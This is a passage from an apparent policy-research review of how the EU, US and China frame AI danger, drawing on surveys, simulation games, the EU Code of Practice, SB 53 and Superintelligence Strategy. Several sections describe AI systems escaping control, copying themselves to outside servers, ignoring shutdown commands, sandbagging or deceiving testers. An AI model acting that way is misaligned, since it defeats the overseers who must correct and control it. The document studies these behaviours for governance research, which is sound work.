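Texts from other places show that governments can share a vocabulary and still worry about different things. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, compared official policy texts from the European Union, the United States and China from 2023 to 2025. They used semantic network analysis, which maps the words that tend to appear near each other.

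A program moved a window of 15 tokens (words or fixed phrases) through each collection and recorded which terms appeared inside it together. Some words turn up together merely because both are common, so the researchers used a measure that corrects for this, called normalised pointwise mutual information:

NPMI(x, y) = log₂[P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y))] ÷ −log₂ P(x, y)

P(x) is the share of windows that contain the term x, and P(x, y) is the share that contain both x and y. The result is 0 if the terms appear together as often as chance would predict, and 1 if neither appears without the other. Guo and Zhang also measured how many others each term was connected to, and which terms had the strongest connections to other well-connected terms. They took this last group to show how each government puts its policy into practice.

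| | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term with the most connections | High risk | Risk | *Anquan* (safety or security) |
| Terms best connected to other influential terms | Conformity assessment, notified body | Education, employment, finance | Generated content, labelling |
| Closest terms to "safety" (NPMI) | Health (0.517), security (0.319) | Robustness (0.383), reliability (0.342) | Stability (0.242), evaluation (0.226) |
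| How Guo and Zhang interpret AI's role | A product to certify | A system to optimise | Infrastructure to keep stable |

Guo and Zhang conclude that Europe, the United States and China regulate different things under the same name. European officials ask whether a product meets standards for health and rights, American officials ask how likely a system is to fail in a particular sector, and Chinese officials ask whether a service could disturb social order. Guo and Zhang call this "structural incommensurability" and think it blocks coordination even between governments that want to cooperate.

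The American result is based on very little text. A window of 15 tokens that moves one token at a time passes over each occurrence of a word 15 times. "Employment" occurs 16 times in the American texts and falls within 240 windows. "Robustness" and "reliability" each fall within only 15, which implies that each word occurs once. The claim that American policy treats safety as an engineering property may therefore come from one or two sentences. The European result is much better supported, since "health" occurs 83 times.

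Here too, the choice of documents can affect whether the United States appears focused on regulation or strategy. The main American terms in Guo and Zhang's network include no words for enemies or armed forces, whereas Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells found hundreds of passages about them. Both studies include Biden's executive order, but Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also covered a national security commission and a report on military AI.

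Guo and Zhang acknowledge that policy texts describe what governments intend, which may differ from what officials do. Their conclusion about coordination also seems too strong, because governments might agree on a few dangerous behaviours without agreeing on what safety means. If an AI agent disabled its own off switch, for example, a European inspector could refuse to certify it, an American agency could call it unreliable, and a Chinese official could reject it as a danger to stability. They would use different tests, but all of them would have a reason to keep it off the market.

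### What China's government describes as the threat

The link between safety and stability in the Chinese texts fits with earlier work on China's politics of AI. In *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China*, Zeng (2021) examined official discourse and argued that the central government was securitizing AI to mobilise a domestic audience that included local governments, companies, intellectuals and the general public. Old anxieties about falling behind in technology, the government's concern for its own survival and its rivalry with other great powers made the message persuasive.

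On this account, national securitization is partly a way for a government to get its own country to work harder on AI. Zeng thinks it could backfire by making policy inward-looking and nationalistic, which would damage China's AI industry and its hopes of leading the field.

According to Zeng's *ChatGPT as a security threat* (2025), ChatGPT's success made Chinese officials anxious about losing the technological competition and about threats to ideology and the regime. The government responded with rules for generative AI meant to preserve domestic stability.

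Here the danger comes from an AI system, but the system may be aligned. A foreign chatbot that answers frankly about Chinese politics could be doing exactly what its developers wanted. Conversely, a Chinese company's model that produces banned content against its developers' wishes is misaligned in a narrow sense. Officials who check models for such content examine AI behaviour closely, and some of their testing methods might help find other unwanted behaviour. But a model that produces nothing objectionable could still be hiding its aims from its testers.

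### A risk frame with AI as the outsider

*Fortifying Digital Europe* (Lingevičius, 2025), a doctoral dissertation at Vilnius University, applies Corry's concept of riskification to the European Union's AI policy from April 2018, when the European Commission published its first AI strategy, to August 2024, when the AI Act came into force. Its findings differ from most accounts of riskification, which assume that risks have no clear enemy.

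For a dissertation, Lingevičius collected 75 documents from European institutions and interviewed 11 officials and experts involved in the policy. Lingevičius then took 658 passages that mention risk from this material and sorted them into four groups. Three follow Corry: what needs protection, which conditions could make harm possible, and how institutions propose to govern those conditions. Lingevičius added the fourth, international engagement, because governments often discuss AI in terms of global competition.

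The EU institutions wanted above all to protect fundamental rights and democracy. They feared that AI would intrude on people's privacy, discriminate against them and, in the most extreme case, become autonomous. The Commission defined AI in technical terms, as a collection of technologies that combine data, algorithms and computing power. But members of the European Parliament also worried about a conscious AI with "spurious motivations" and insisted that AI must never replace human decisions about the use of weapons.

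Lingevičius calls the resulting aim "agentic security", which means protecting people's ability to stay in control and make decisions as AI develops. In this view, AI itself is the "other" that people must keep subordinate. The proposed response is still typical of risk politics, with standards, expert assessments and routine supervision instead of emergency powers.

This is the closest any of these studies comes to the fear of losing control. It suggests that institutions can treat AI as a kind of outsider without declaring an emergency or choosing a foreign enemy. That is relevant to the concern that a risk frame will be too diffuse to keep attention on the AI.

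European texts that mention foreign rivals often present them as making the danger from AI worse. The European Parliament accused Russia and China of developing autonomous weapons with little regard for the risk to humanity. It saw danger in both the weapons and the countries building them.

Even so, Lingevičius finds that the Union increasingly sees itself as a fortress. It wants to apply its rules to anyone who enters its market, depend less on other powers and persuade the rest of the world to adopt its approach. Officials could judge their success by Europe's influence over global standards and pay less attention to whether those standards keep people in control of AI.

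The method makes some of these results more likely than others, because Lingevičius selected passages that mentioned risk and sorted them into categories from a theory of riskification. This selection would have excluded a passage that called for emergency action without using the word "risk". The dissertation is therefore good evidence of what European institutions mean by risk, but weaker evidence that they prefer to speak of risks rather than threats.

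"Autonomy" is also broader than misalignment. One of the Parliament's examples was an autonomous weapon that fails because of badly written code or an enemy's cyberattack, neither of which requires the weapon to pursue an aim of its own.

### Measuring attention to misalignment

None of these studies measures how much attention officials or experts pay to misalignment itself. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells counted "control" without separating its meanings. Guo and Zhang list no term for alignment or loss of control among the main terms in any of their three networks. The subject may have been rare, or their program may have split "loss of control" into separate words, as it would have done unless they had told it to keep the phrase together. Broader terms on the European list, such as "systemic risk" and "oversight", could also cover some concern about misalignment.

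A direct measurement would sort passages about AI causing harm by what goes wrong: a person misuses a system that works as intended, the system breaks down, a rival gains an advantage, or the AI pursues an aim that nobody gave it. Two people would code each passage separately, without knowing who wrote it, and compare their answers.

The next step would be to examine the measures each text contains. One strategy might mention loss of control 20 times but assign all its tasks to the armed forces and to officials who restrict exports to a rival. Another might mention it only twice but require every AI company to prove that it can shut its systems down. A count of phrases would score the first strategy ten times higher, although only the second includes a measure for dealing with an AI that stops obeying.

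## What experiments and simulation games show about framing

Knowing which descriptions of AI came before which policies would not show whether the descriptions caused the policies. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) blames the "arms race" frame for weak regulation at home and vague, voluntary promises abroad. That may be right, but there were other causes too. On the day of Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap model that performed about as well as some of OpenAI's best. According to TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*, the release strengthened the White House's belief that American companies had to move faster. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that the next day Alexandr Wang, then head of the American company Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement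 telling the president that America must win the "AI War". When the government promised that July to remove "onerous regulation", it could have been responding to the frame, the lobbying or DeepSeek's model.

An experiment can separate these causes because researchers randomly assign each person a description to read. Large groups will be similar on average in their politics and in what they have already heard about China, so a clear difference in their answers probably comes from the wording.

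Ordinary surveys can't show what would happen if a minister made someone more worried about AI. One survey, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found that people who see AI as riskier have a stronger preference for safety over innovation. But in *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey of nine countries, people who saw AI as riskier were also more likely to support military AI. The researchers had predicted the opposite, and they suggest that some people who call AI risky may just mean that it is important.

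### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Critics of existential-risk warnings often say the warnings distract people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants were American in the first and third experiments, and half American and half British in the second.

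Three groups of participants each read five headlines with short introductions, about either AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ in topic but not in writing style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

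The table shows the effect of reading the existential headlines, compared with reading no headlines, in points on each scale. An asterisk marks results that were not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

| Rating | Study 1 (3,000 people) | Study 2 (3,000 people) | Study 3 (4,800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
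| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42* | +0.11* |

The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With the usual 5 per cent threshold, about three of 69 tests would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

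The headlines made people take existential harm more seriously, and in the first study they also increased concern about immediate harm. In the second study, concern about immediate harm fell by 0.42 points, a change that narrowly missed statistical significance. Perhaps a deepfake seems less serious to someone who has just read about extinction. The larger third study did not find this fall, but its participants rated every statement in each category, while those in the second rated only one. The evidence leans against the idea that the headlines distract people from immediate harm, though less firmly than the paper's title suggests.

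Distraction is also hard to detect when people rate each harm separately, because they can give every harm a high score, while a legislator with limited time for AI has to choose which harms to address. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the result is evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulation.

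The experiments also varied which danger people read about. To compare the threat frame with the risk frame, researchers would have to describe the same danger in both frames. The published ratings concern only what AI might do, so they can't show whether anyone's attention moved to a rival state.

### Racing China or sharing a danger

The nearest thing to a test of rivalry is a survey experiment in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a January 2019 report by a research group then at the University of Oxford. It divided 2,000 Americans at random into four groups. Everyone read that analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Three of the groups then read a short news article:

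- The first article said the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China, and quoted a senior official of the National Security Council.
- The second said the arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, and quoted Elon Musk.
- The third gave the same warning about war, but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

Respondents rated their agreement with two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, for instance on common safety standards, even if this meant giving up some American advantages.

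According to GovAI, the second article reduced agreement with the military statement by 27 per cent. Respondents answered on a scale of agreement, so this doesn't mean that 27 per cent of them changed their minds. Neither the call to stay ahead nor the appeal to common humanity had much effect.

These results do not show that race language is harmless. Everyone, including the control group, had already read that a race was beginning, so the first article mostly repeated what they had been told. The second and third articles also quoted different people, and some readers may have trusted Musk more than Hawking. Both articles described the danger as a war and did not mention an AI system that people could not control.

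Many respondents saw no conflict between competing and cooperating. Of those who wanted cooperation with China, 29 per cent also wanted more military investment. Across the whole sample, answers to the two statements had a correlation of −0.05, where −1 would mean the answers were exact opposites and 0 that they were unrelated. In GovAI's *Appendix C*, the correlation is −0.12 among those who read the second article and −0.06 in the control group. GovAI takes this as a sign that the article made people see a trade-off, but with about 500 people in each group, a gap that small could easily be due to chance.

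GovAI also asked how likely the United States and China were to cooperate on particular problems. Respondents thought cooperation was most likely on aligning AI with human values, at 48 per cent on average, and least likely on preventing abusive surveillance, at 40 per cent. At least before ChatGPT, Americans did not see alignment as an especially hard problem to cooperate on with China.

More recent polls also suggest that people can want both safety and a national lead. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* concludes that public opinion broadly matches the White House's view of AI development as a race. But in April 2026, Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reported that most voters, when forced to choose, preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. The results may differ because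 only the second poll made people choose between the two. Neither poll randomly assigned people to different wordings, so they cannot show whether the wording mattered.

### Forty-three games about an AI race

Survey respondents read a few lines and risk nothing by their answers, while players in simulation games at least face opponents who respond. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of the game Intelligence Rising, held between September 2020 and July 2024.

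Players form four teams, two for governments and two for technology companies. Each turn covers two years. A team chooses up to two policies and divides its research effort without knowing what the others will do, and it can keep either choice secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, often by rolling dice. The teams are working towards "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Any team that deploys it must roll for safety, and one unsafe system is enough to cause a bad ending for everyone.

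Most sessions had 8 to 12 players, who were generally better informed about AI than the public. At least 39 of the 43 sessions included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. The clients included AI companies, think tanks, insurers and university courses, but the client list has no category for governments.

Companies almost always raced when all research was public. In most games, governments raced by funding companies or buying their services, and in a large minority they competed directly. Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or develop the technology jointly, and at least one party with a strong research programme usually tried to break it.

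In almost every game, someone argued for AI safety. Companies spent much of their time telling governments how important it was, but often put it off in their own research. No team delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of an imminent safety concern, although facilitators explicitly offered that choice in almost every game.

Attention to rivals sometimes undid successful safety work. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from deploying its system. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say this happened even when the leader had been careful, because its rival feared permanent domination by a country with different values. They came to think that a good outcome often requires states to agree beforehand that each will keep its autonomy. Games also tended to go better when players paused before reaching the most advanced AI, which gave them time to check that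 it was safe.

The rules may explain much of these results. A rival team sits in the same room and makes moves that players have to respond to, while a misaligned AI appears mainly as a roll of the dice at the end. Each team also has its own victory conditions. Players would probably watch their rivals closely in such a game no matter how the danger was described beforehand.

The findings come from the memories of the three facilitators, who also designed the game, decided what players' actions achieved and helped write the study. They filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games, so words like "often" and "usually" in the findings reflect impressions more than counts. They acknowledge most of these problems. But even perfect records would not isolate the effect of a frame, because nobody gave some groups a threat briefing and others a risk briefing.

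TIME watched a session in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. The American team blocked all chip exports to China, which raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. By 2027 in the game, human-level AI was within reach, and no team had spent anything on safety that turn. One team then deployed a model without being sure it was safe, and the model escaped control and killed everyone. TIME notes that the game's rules assume powerful AI will arrive soon and probably be dangerous. Gruetzemacher, who moderated, said he wanted players to feel how quickly things could go wrong. That aim is reasonable for teaching, but it makes the session poor evidence of what governments would do.

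Real officials have run similar exercises. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told TIME that he began one in 2022 to anticipate American and Chinese moves in an AI race, but he would not say how it ended.

### When the attacker turns out to be an AI

A newer game from the research organisation RAND is more relevant to where attention goes, because its players learn halfway through that they are dealing with a loss of control. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four two-hour runs in which participants played the American president's senior security advisers. Current or former government officials filled 17 of the 50 places, including all 11 in the last run.

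In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the story, investigators trace it to AI agents that are spreading around the world outside anyone's control.

Participants wanted very different responses depending on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted to work quickly with China to lock down networks. They thought they could not do both. In every run, they said international cooperation, including with China, would be vital against a rogue AI, and they wanted a back channel to Beijing ready in advance.

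This is encouraging because it suggests that security officials will not always turn a loss of control into a contest with a rival. But the participants cooperated after they knew for certain that AI agents were responsible. In a real crisis, officials might have to act before they know the cause, as in the game's first turn, when every group asked who was most likely to blame. Some rivalry also remained, since participants wanted ways to deter China and other states from exploiting the emergency.

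The participants were also responding to new facts about the attacker rather than to a new description of the same facts. They wanted to counterattack the rogue agents, perhaps even with electromagnetic pulse weapons, which fits the threat frame, but also to have stronger cyberdefences, backup systems and off switches built into machines, which fit the risk frame. They considered some of the defensive measures worth taking whoever was responsible.

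### How to test the two frames directly

No published experiment seems to have compared the threat frame with the risk frame for AI. *Beyond Killer Robots* leaves framing effects to future research and suggests testing whether strategic cues turn worries about military AI into support for it.

A direct test could give all participants the same invented report, in which an AI agent at an American company has copied itself to outside servers and ignored shutdown commands for six hours, and a Chinese company is building a similar agent. One group would then read that such systems threaten the country's survival and that the government must be ready to destroy them. Another would read that companies give such systems more access than anyone can supervise, and that the country needs permanent limits on that access. Two more groups would read the same texts with "humanity" in place of the country,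 and a fifth would read only the report.

The texts should have the same length and speaker, to avoid the problem with Musk and Hawking. They should also state the same probability and scale of harm, or researchers might only be comparing a frightening text with a mild one. Researchers could not remove every difference in urgency, because urgency is part of the threat frame.

The outcome should force a choice, since people who can support everything often do. Participants could divide 100 points of government spending among five programmes:

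- testing and monitoring AI systems at home
- inspecting Chinese and American laboratories jointly with China
- providing manual backups for hospitals and power stations
- gathering intelligence on Chinese AI projects
- building more advanced AI before China does

The main measure would be the share for the last two programmes, which are aimed at the rival. The share for backups would show whether attention had moved to society's general resilience. Participants could also describe the main danger in their own words before seeing the list, so that the options did not influence their answers.

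Suppose the shares typically vary by about 25 points from person to person (the standard deviation), and the researchers want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 5 points between two groups. The number of people needed in each group is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 25² ÷ 5² ≈ 392

An experiment with five groups would need about 2,000 people, the size of GovAI's survey. It would need about twice as many to test whether the frame matters more when the nation is at stake than when humanity is.

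If the risk texts reduced spending on the rival regardless of who was to be protected, that would support Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, who think the description of the danger matters most. If spending fell only when the group to be protected changed from the nation to humanity, Sears's theory would look better. A null result would suggest that one short text is too weak to affect spending, though years of repetition might still do so.

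The same test would be more informative with officials, and it could be run in RAND's exercises. RAND ran another *Infinite Potential* scenario, about a virus made with AI, ten times with 119 participants (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026). If the briefing varied only between runs, there would be only ten groups to compare, because players in the same room influence each other. Researchers could avoid this problem by giving each official a randomly chosen briefing and asking for a private spending plan before anyone speaks.

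## Rules and agencies built on each frame

Standing policy is better evidence of where attention goes than an experiment in which officials divide imaginary money, because a government that passes a law or founds an agency commits staff and budgets to it for years. The four questions about attention apply to policy too: who or what policymakers name as the source of harm, who bears the duties, what is monitored, and what counts as success.

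### Loss of control in European and Californian law

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which it treats as a source of "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 calculations. Recital 110 in its preamble lists loss of control among the risks that need attention, describing it as "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent".

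The practical detail is in the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission in 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses must show in another way that it meets the Act's duties. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part on systemic risk. Every signatory must assess four dangers: attacks or accidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials; large cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The Code lists misalignment, deception, self-replication and resistance to having goals changed among the causes of loss of control.

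This is very close to riskification as Corry describes it. The Code's list of risk sources covers what a model can do, how it tends to behave and the conditions in which people run it, such as its access to critical infrastructure and the level of human oversight. The drafters wrote "risk modelling" instead of "threat modelling", which engineers often use, because the latter has a specific meaning in cybersecurity, so the word choice is not evidence of a frame.

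A signatory has to take these steps over loss of control:

1. Write out scenarios in which people lose control of the model, then test it for the abilities and tendencies that could lead there. The tests must reduce the chance that the model deceives its testers, for instance by underperforming on purpose.
2. Estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be.
3. Define measurable levels of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached, and use them to explain what risk is acceptable. The company must leave a safety margin in case its safeguards fail or something subverts them.
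4. Go ahead with development, release or use only if the risk is acceptable. Otherwise the company must add safeguards and repeat the assessment, and if necessary withhold or recall the model.
5. Send the EU's AI Office a report that justifies the decision before putting the model on the market.

In all four answers, AI models and the way people run them are the source of harm, developers bear the duties, and success means keeping the risk acceptable. For monitoring, developers must usually also give outside evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards.

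The Code does little to address racing, however. It lists 13 circumstances that can make a model dangerous, and competition between companies or states is not one of them, though the list is open-ended. The company that cut its grid agent's testing from a year to three months would have to show that the agent was safe enough, but nothing on the list would prompt anyone to ask why it had shortened the testing.

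The experts who chaired the drafting also worried about enforcement. They wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff and complained that nobody there was responsible for following the frontier of AI development. They had written the rules for 5 to 15 developers, but the threshold of 10^25 calculations could cover hundreds of models within a few years. A small office could then overlook the most dangerous systems even if concern about China played no part in its decisions.

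California's lighter law, SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, covers developers of the most advanced, or "frontier", models. Under the bill's text, in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), a model's "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" is a catastrophic risk if the consequences could be large enough. The other two kinds of catastrophic risk, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly, are expert help with weapons of mass destruction, and cyberattacks or serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight.

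The table compares the two sets of rules. The descriptions of the reporting duties come from BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*.

| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | People can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | A model evades the control of its developer or user |
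| Size of harm | A significant impact on the EU market | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident |
| Before release | Assess the risk, and proceed only if it is acceptable | Publish a report on the model's abilities, limits and risk assessments |
| Use inside the company | The same duty to proceed only if the risk is acceptable | Send risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months |
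| After an incident | Report within two days if it irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, or five for a serious cybersecurity breach | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent |

SB 53's $1 billion threshold is a little below the $1.4 billion that Stix and colleagues use to separate deviation from bounded loss of control, so the law is aimed at serious cases. Its duty to report incidents is even narrower in one respect, because a loss of control counts as an incident when it causes death or bodily injury, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). An agent that copied itself to outside servers and hurt nobody would not meet that test, although Wharton's summary also mentions deliberate evasion of safeguards, which might cover it. Even if it were reported, outside researchers might not hear about it, because the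 law exempts incident reports from California's public records act, as the legislative digest on Plural Policy shows.

SB 53 also excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government, so it would not count the danger from a federal crash programme to build superintelligence as catastrophic. The exclusion probably reflects the limits of a US state's power more than a choice of frame, but it leaves out the kind of project that a threat frame is most likely to produce.

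Both sets of rules rely on safety frameworks that developers write themselves. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they "approach" catastrophic risk, as *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* puts it, but lets them choose the approach. METR, which evaluates AI models, has published a sample, *Safety & Security Framework* (2025), that covers the Code's four dangers, including loss of control. Since February 2025, Google DeepMind's framework has included a section on deceptive alignment, in which a model deliberately undermines human control. An update that September extended this approach to models that might interfere with their operators' ability to direct or shut them down.

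### The Action Plan, export controls and two renamed institutes

On taking office, Donald Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and asked for a plan to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. The White House published the plan in July 2025 as *Winning the Race*. It aims for a national lead in AI and proposes to remove regulation, build data centres faster, sell American AI to allies and enforce export controls more strictly.

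The plan still recommends that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, lead a programme on AI control and interpretability, the study of how a model works inside. The stated reason is that officials can hardly rely on unpredictable systems in defence, where lives are at stake. This work could help with misalignment whatever the motive behind it. But the duty falls on government researchers, and no company has to hold a model back until they succeed.

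Export controls have less to do with loss of control. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China. The rules apply to chip sellers, and officials monitor where the chips end up, so no one learns from the controls how an AI system behaves. Slowing a careless foreign laboratory might still lower the total risk, provided American companies did not become careless themselves once they faced less competition. Despite the language of survival, the government has also traded this safeguard for money, which the Copenhagen School calls normal politics. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the American government 15 per cent of their revenue from certain chip sales in China in return for export licences.

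Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Ministers said it would concentrate on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not address bias or freedom of speech. The institute continued to work on loss of control. In April it published tests of whether models could copy themselves to other computers, and in July it announced the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £15 million for research on keeping AI systems under control.

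The American AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. The Commerce Department told it to focus on "demonstrable" risks and gave cybersecurity, biological and chemical weapons as examples, but not loss of control. The department also told it to assess foreign AI systems and the state of international competition. The Action Plan soon gave the centre a part in DARPA's programme on control. Work on loss of control thus continued in a weaker form than in Britain, as research that supports another agency's goal.

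Both agencies dropped "safety" from their names, but only the British one adopted "security". A new name is evidently a poor guide to an agency's work.

### *Superintelligence Strategy* as a mixed case

Some writers describe loss of control in national security terms from the start. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) names three threats to a nation: rival states, terrorists and uncontrolled AI systems. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang is the executive who paid for the "AI War" advertisement.

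"Superintelligence Strategy" describes three ways to lose control of AI. Companies and armies might hand over one decision after another until they can no longer manage without AI. One person might release a capable agent with no safeguards. Or AI systems might take over AI research and improve themselves faster than anyone can follow, which the paper calls an intelligence recursion. It describes losing control of a full-speed recursion as "highly likely and the default" with today's safeguards.

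Rivalry makes this worse in their account, because officials who fear defeat may accept a risk of losing control above 10 per cent. They contrast this with the Manhattan Project, whose scientists feared that the first atomic device might ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable chance at three in a million. A 10 per cent risk is about 33,000 times higher. If three powers each took such a gamble independently, the chance that at least one of them lost control would be:

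1 − 0.9³ ≈ 0.27, or 27 per cent.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose deterrence. A state that races towards superintelligence endangers other states whether it keeps control of the system or loses it, so those states have reason to stop it. They also have the means, since data centres are hard to hide and harder to defend. Rivals could begin with espionage, then corrupt a training run, then attack the power supply and, as a last resort, fire missiles. A government that expects this has less reason to start racing. Hendrycks and colleagues call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and believe it already exists. To keep it stable, they recommend building data centres far from cities, making clear which projects would provoke an attack, and letting AI inspectors check a rival's data centre without revealing its secrets.

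The *Strategy* gives mixed answers to the four questions. It names AI systems as one of three sources of harm and recommends measures aimed at them, such as limiting a model's hacking skills, cutting it off from outside networks and checking it for signs of deception. Hendrycks and colleagues admit that every such measure uses computing power and that competition tempts developers to skip them. But the monitoring they propose is largely of other states and of where chips go. Even so, the *Strategy* is very different from Aschenbrenner's essay, because it rejects an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence and treats a reckless project at home as much as a target as a foreign one.

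Deterrence deals mainly with the recursion. When firms gradually come to depend on AI, there is no single project to sabotage, and someone who releases a dangerous agent out of conviction may not be deterred by missiles. To stop terrorists and others like them, the *Strategy* relies on denying them chips and models. It proposes that governments treat advanced chips like enriched uranium, with licences, inspections and chips that report their location. The hope is that China will do the same out of self-interest.

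Even for the recursion, a government has to judge from outside which projects are dangerous. It could attack a careful laboratory by mistake, or miss a reckless one whose data centre looked like any other. In the Intelligence Rising games, players who were behind attacked careful leaders too. Barnett and Scher rate the danger of war under a regime of sabotage as high, which seems fair.

### Leicht's self-fulfilling prophecy

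The *Strategy* assumes that national security agencies will soon play a leading part in AI. A week later, Anton Leicht replied in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* that this was far from settled. He uses "securitisation" to mean moving decisions about AI from civilian and commercial hands to the national security apparatus. This is a looser sense than the Copenhagen School's, but the two kinds of securitisation often occur together.

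In early 2025 Leicht saw little sign of such a move. Military contracts for AI were a tiny part of the American defence budget. When Trump presented Stargate, a private plan to invest $500 billion in computing power for OpenAI, he talked almost entirely about civilian uses. China's leaders treated AI companies more like carmakers than arms manufacturers. Leicht thought a takeover would also be expensive and unpopular with Trump's supporters in the technology industry, who didn't want the government to interfere.

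Leicht attributes the confident predictions of a national security approach to the several groups that gain from them. A leading developer with close government ties is harder for newcomers to displace. Defence contractors win customers. Safety advocates find that Republicans who would never regulate a commercial product might agree to make a strategic one more reliable. Other people hear the predictions, assume that policy is heading that way and rewrite their own proposals to fit. Leicht mocks this reflex with the line "Quick, rename the safety institute!" In his account, the predictions come true because money and policy drafts then accumulate around the national security approach.

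He gives several reasons to resist. Secrecy shuts out experts and voters, and a security programme is hard to undo once companies and agencies depend on it. Such a programme could make war more likely and damage the commercial competition that put American companies ahead. It could also make AI less safe, because a military race gives developers even more reason to cut corners. He directs this last point at people who accept all the other drawbacks because they believe officials would at least take safety seriously.

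If influential people had been predicting securitization for a year and Leicht could still find so little of it, their predictions cannot have had much effect. Later events support his scepticism more than his warning. The Action Plan and the voluntary White House accord of September 2026 both left AI development to private companies. Leicht himself allows that the security agencies' interest might simply be a response to what AI can do, and a government reacting to a real danger would look much like one that had talked itself into a programme.

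### National security as an argument against regulation

Leicht worries about a government that takes over, while *Mutually Assured Deregulation* warns about one that steps back from safety oversight. The paper calls the belief that nations must give up this oversight to win the AI race the "Regulation Sacrifice". It argues that once people equate AI leadership with national survival, ordinary choices about regulation start to look unpatriotic.

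Its best evidence is what companies told the White House in March 2025, when officials asked for ideas for the Action Plan:

- OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". It argued that burdensome state laws could undermine national security, and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government instead.
- Google described a "global AI competition" and wanted federal law to override state laws on frontier models.
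- Amazon linked national security to open markets.
- Anthropic asked agencies to clear away barriers to rapid deployment, but also wanted the government to be able to assess any powerful AI system quickly.

These documents show that companies used the language of national security to ask for lighter regulation, but they are weaker evidence that the language changed what companies wanted. Officials had asked how to sustain American dominance, and Google opened its reply by welcoming that goal in the government's own words, so some of the rhetoric was politeness. Technology firms had made similar arguments long before ChatGPT. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 Senate hearing included the argument that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

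In its submission, Anthropic used the same national security vocabulary to ask for more government testing, so national security can evidently be a reason to inspect AI systems as well as to leave developers alone.

This argument did not always succeed. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which supporters said the country needed to avoid losing the race to China. The ban never became law, and California enacted SB 53 four months after the House vote. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* describes a similar dynamic in China. The country's 2023 rules for generative AI dropped a proposed licensing scheme that would have slowed its companies, but kept strict content controls that protected the regime.

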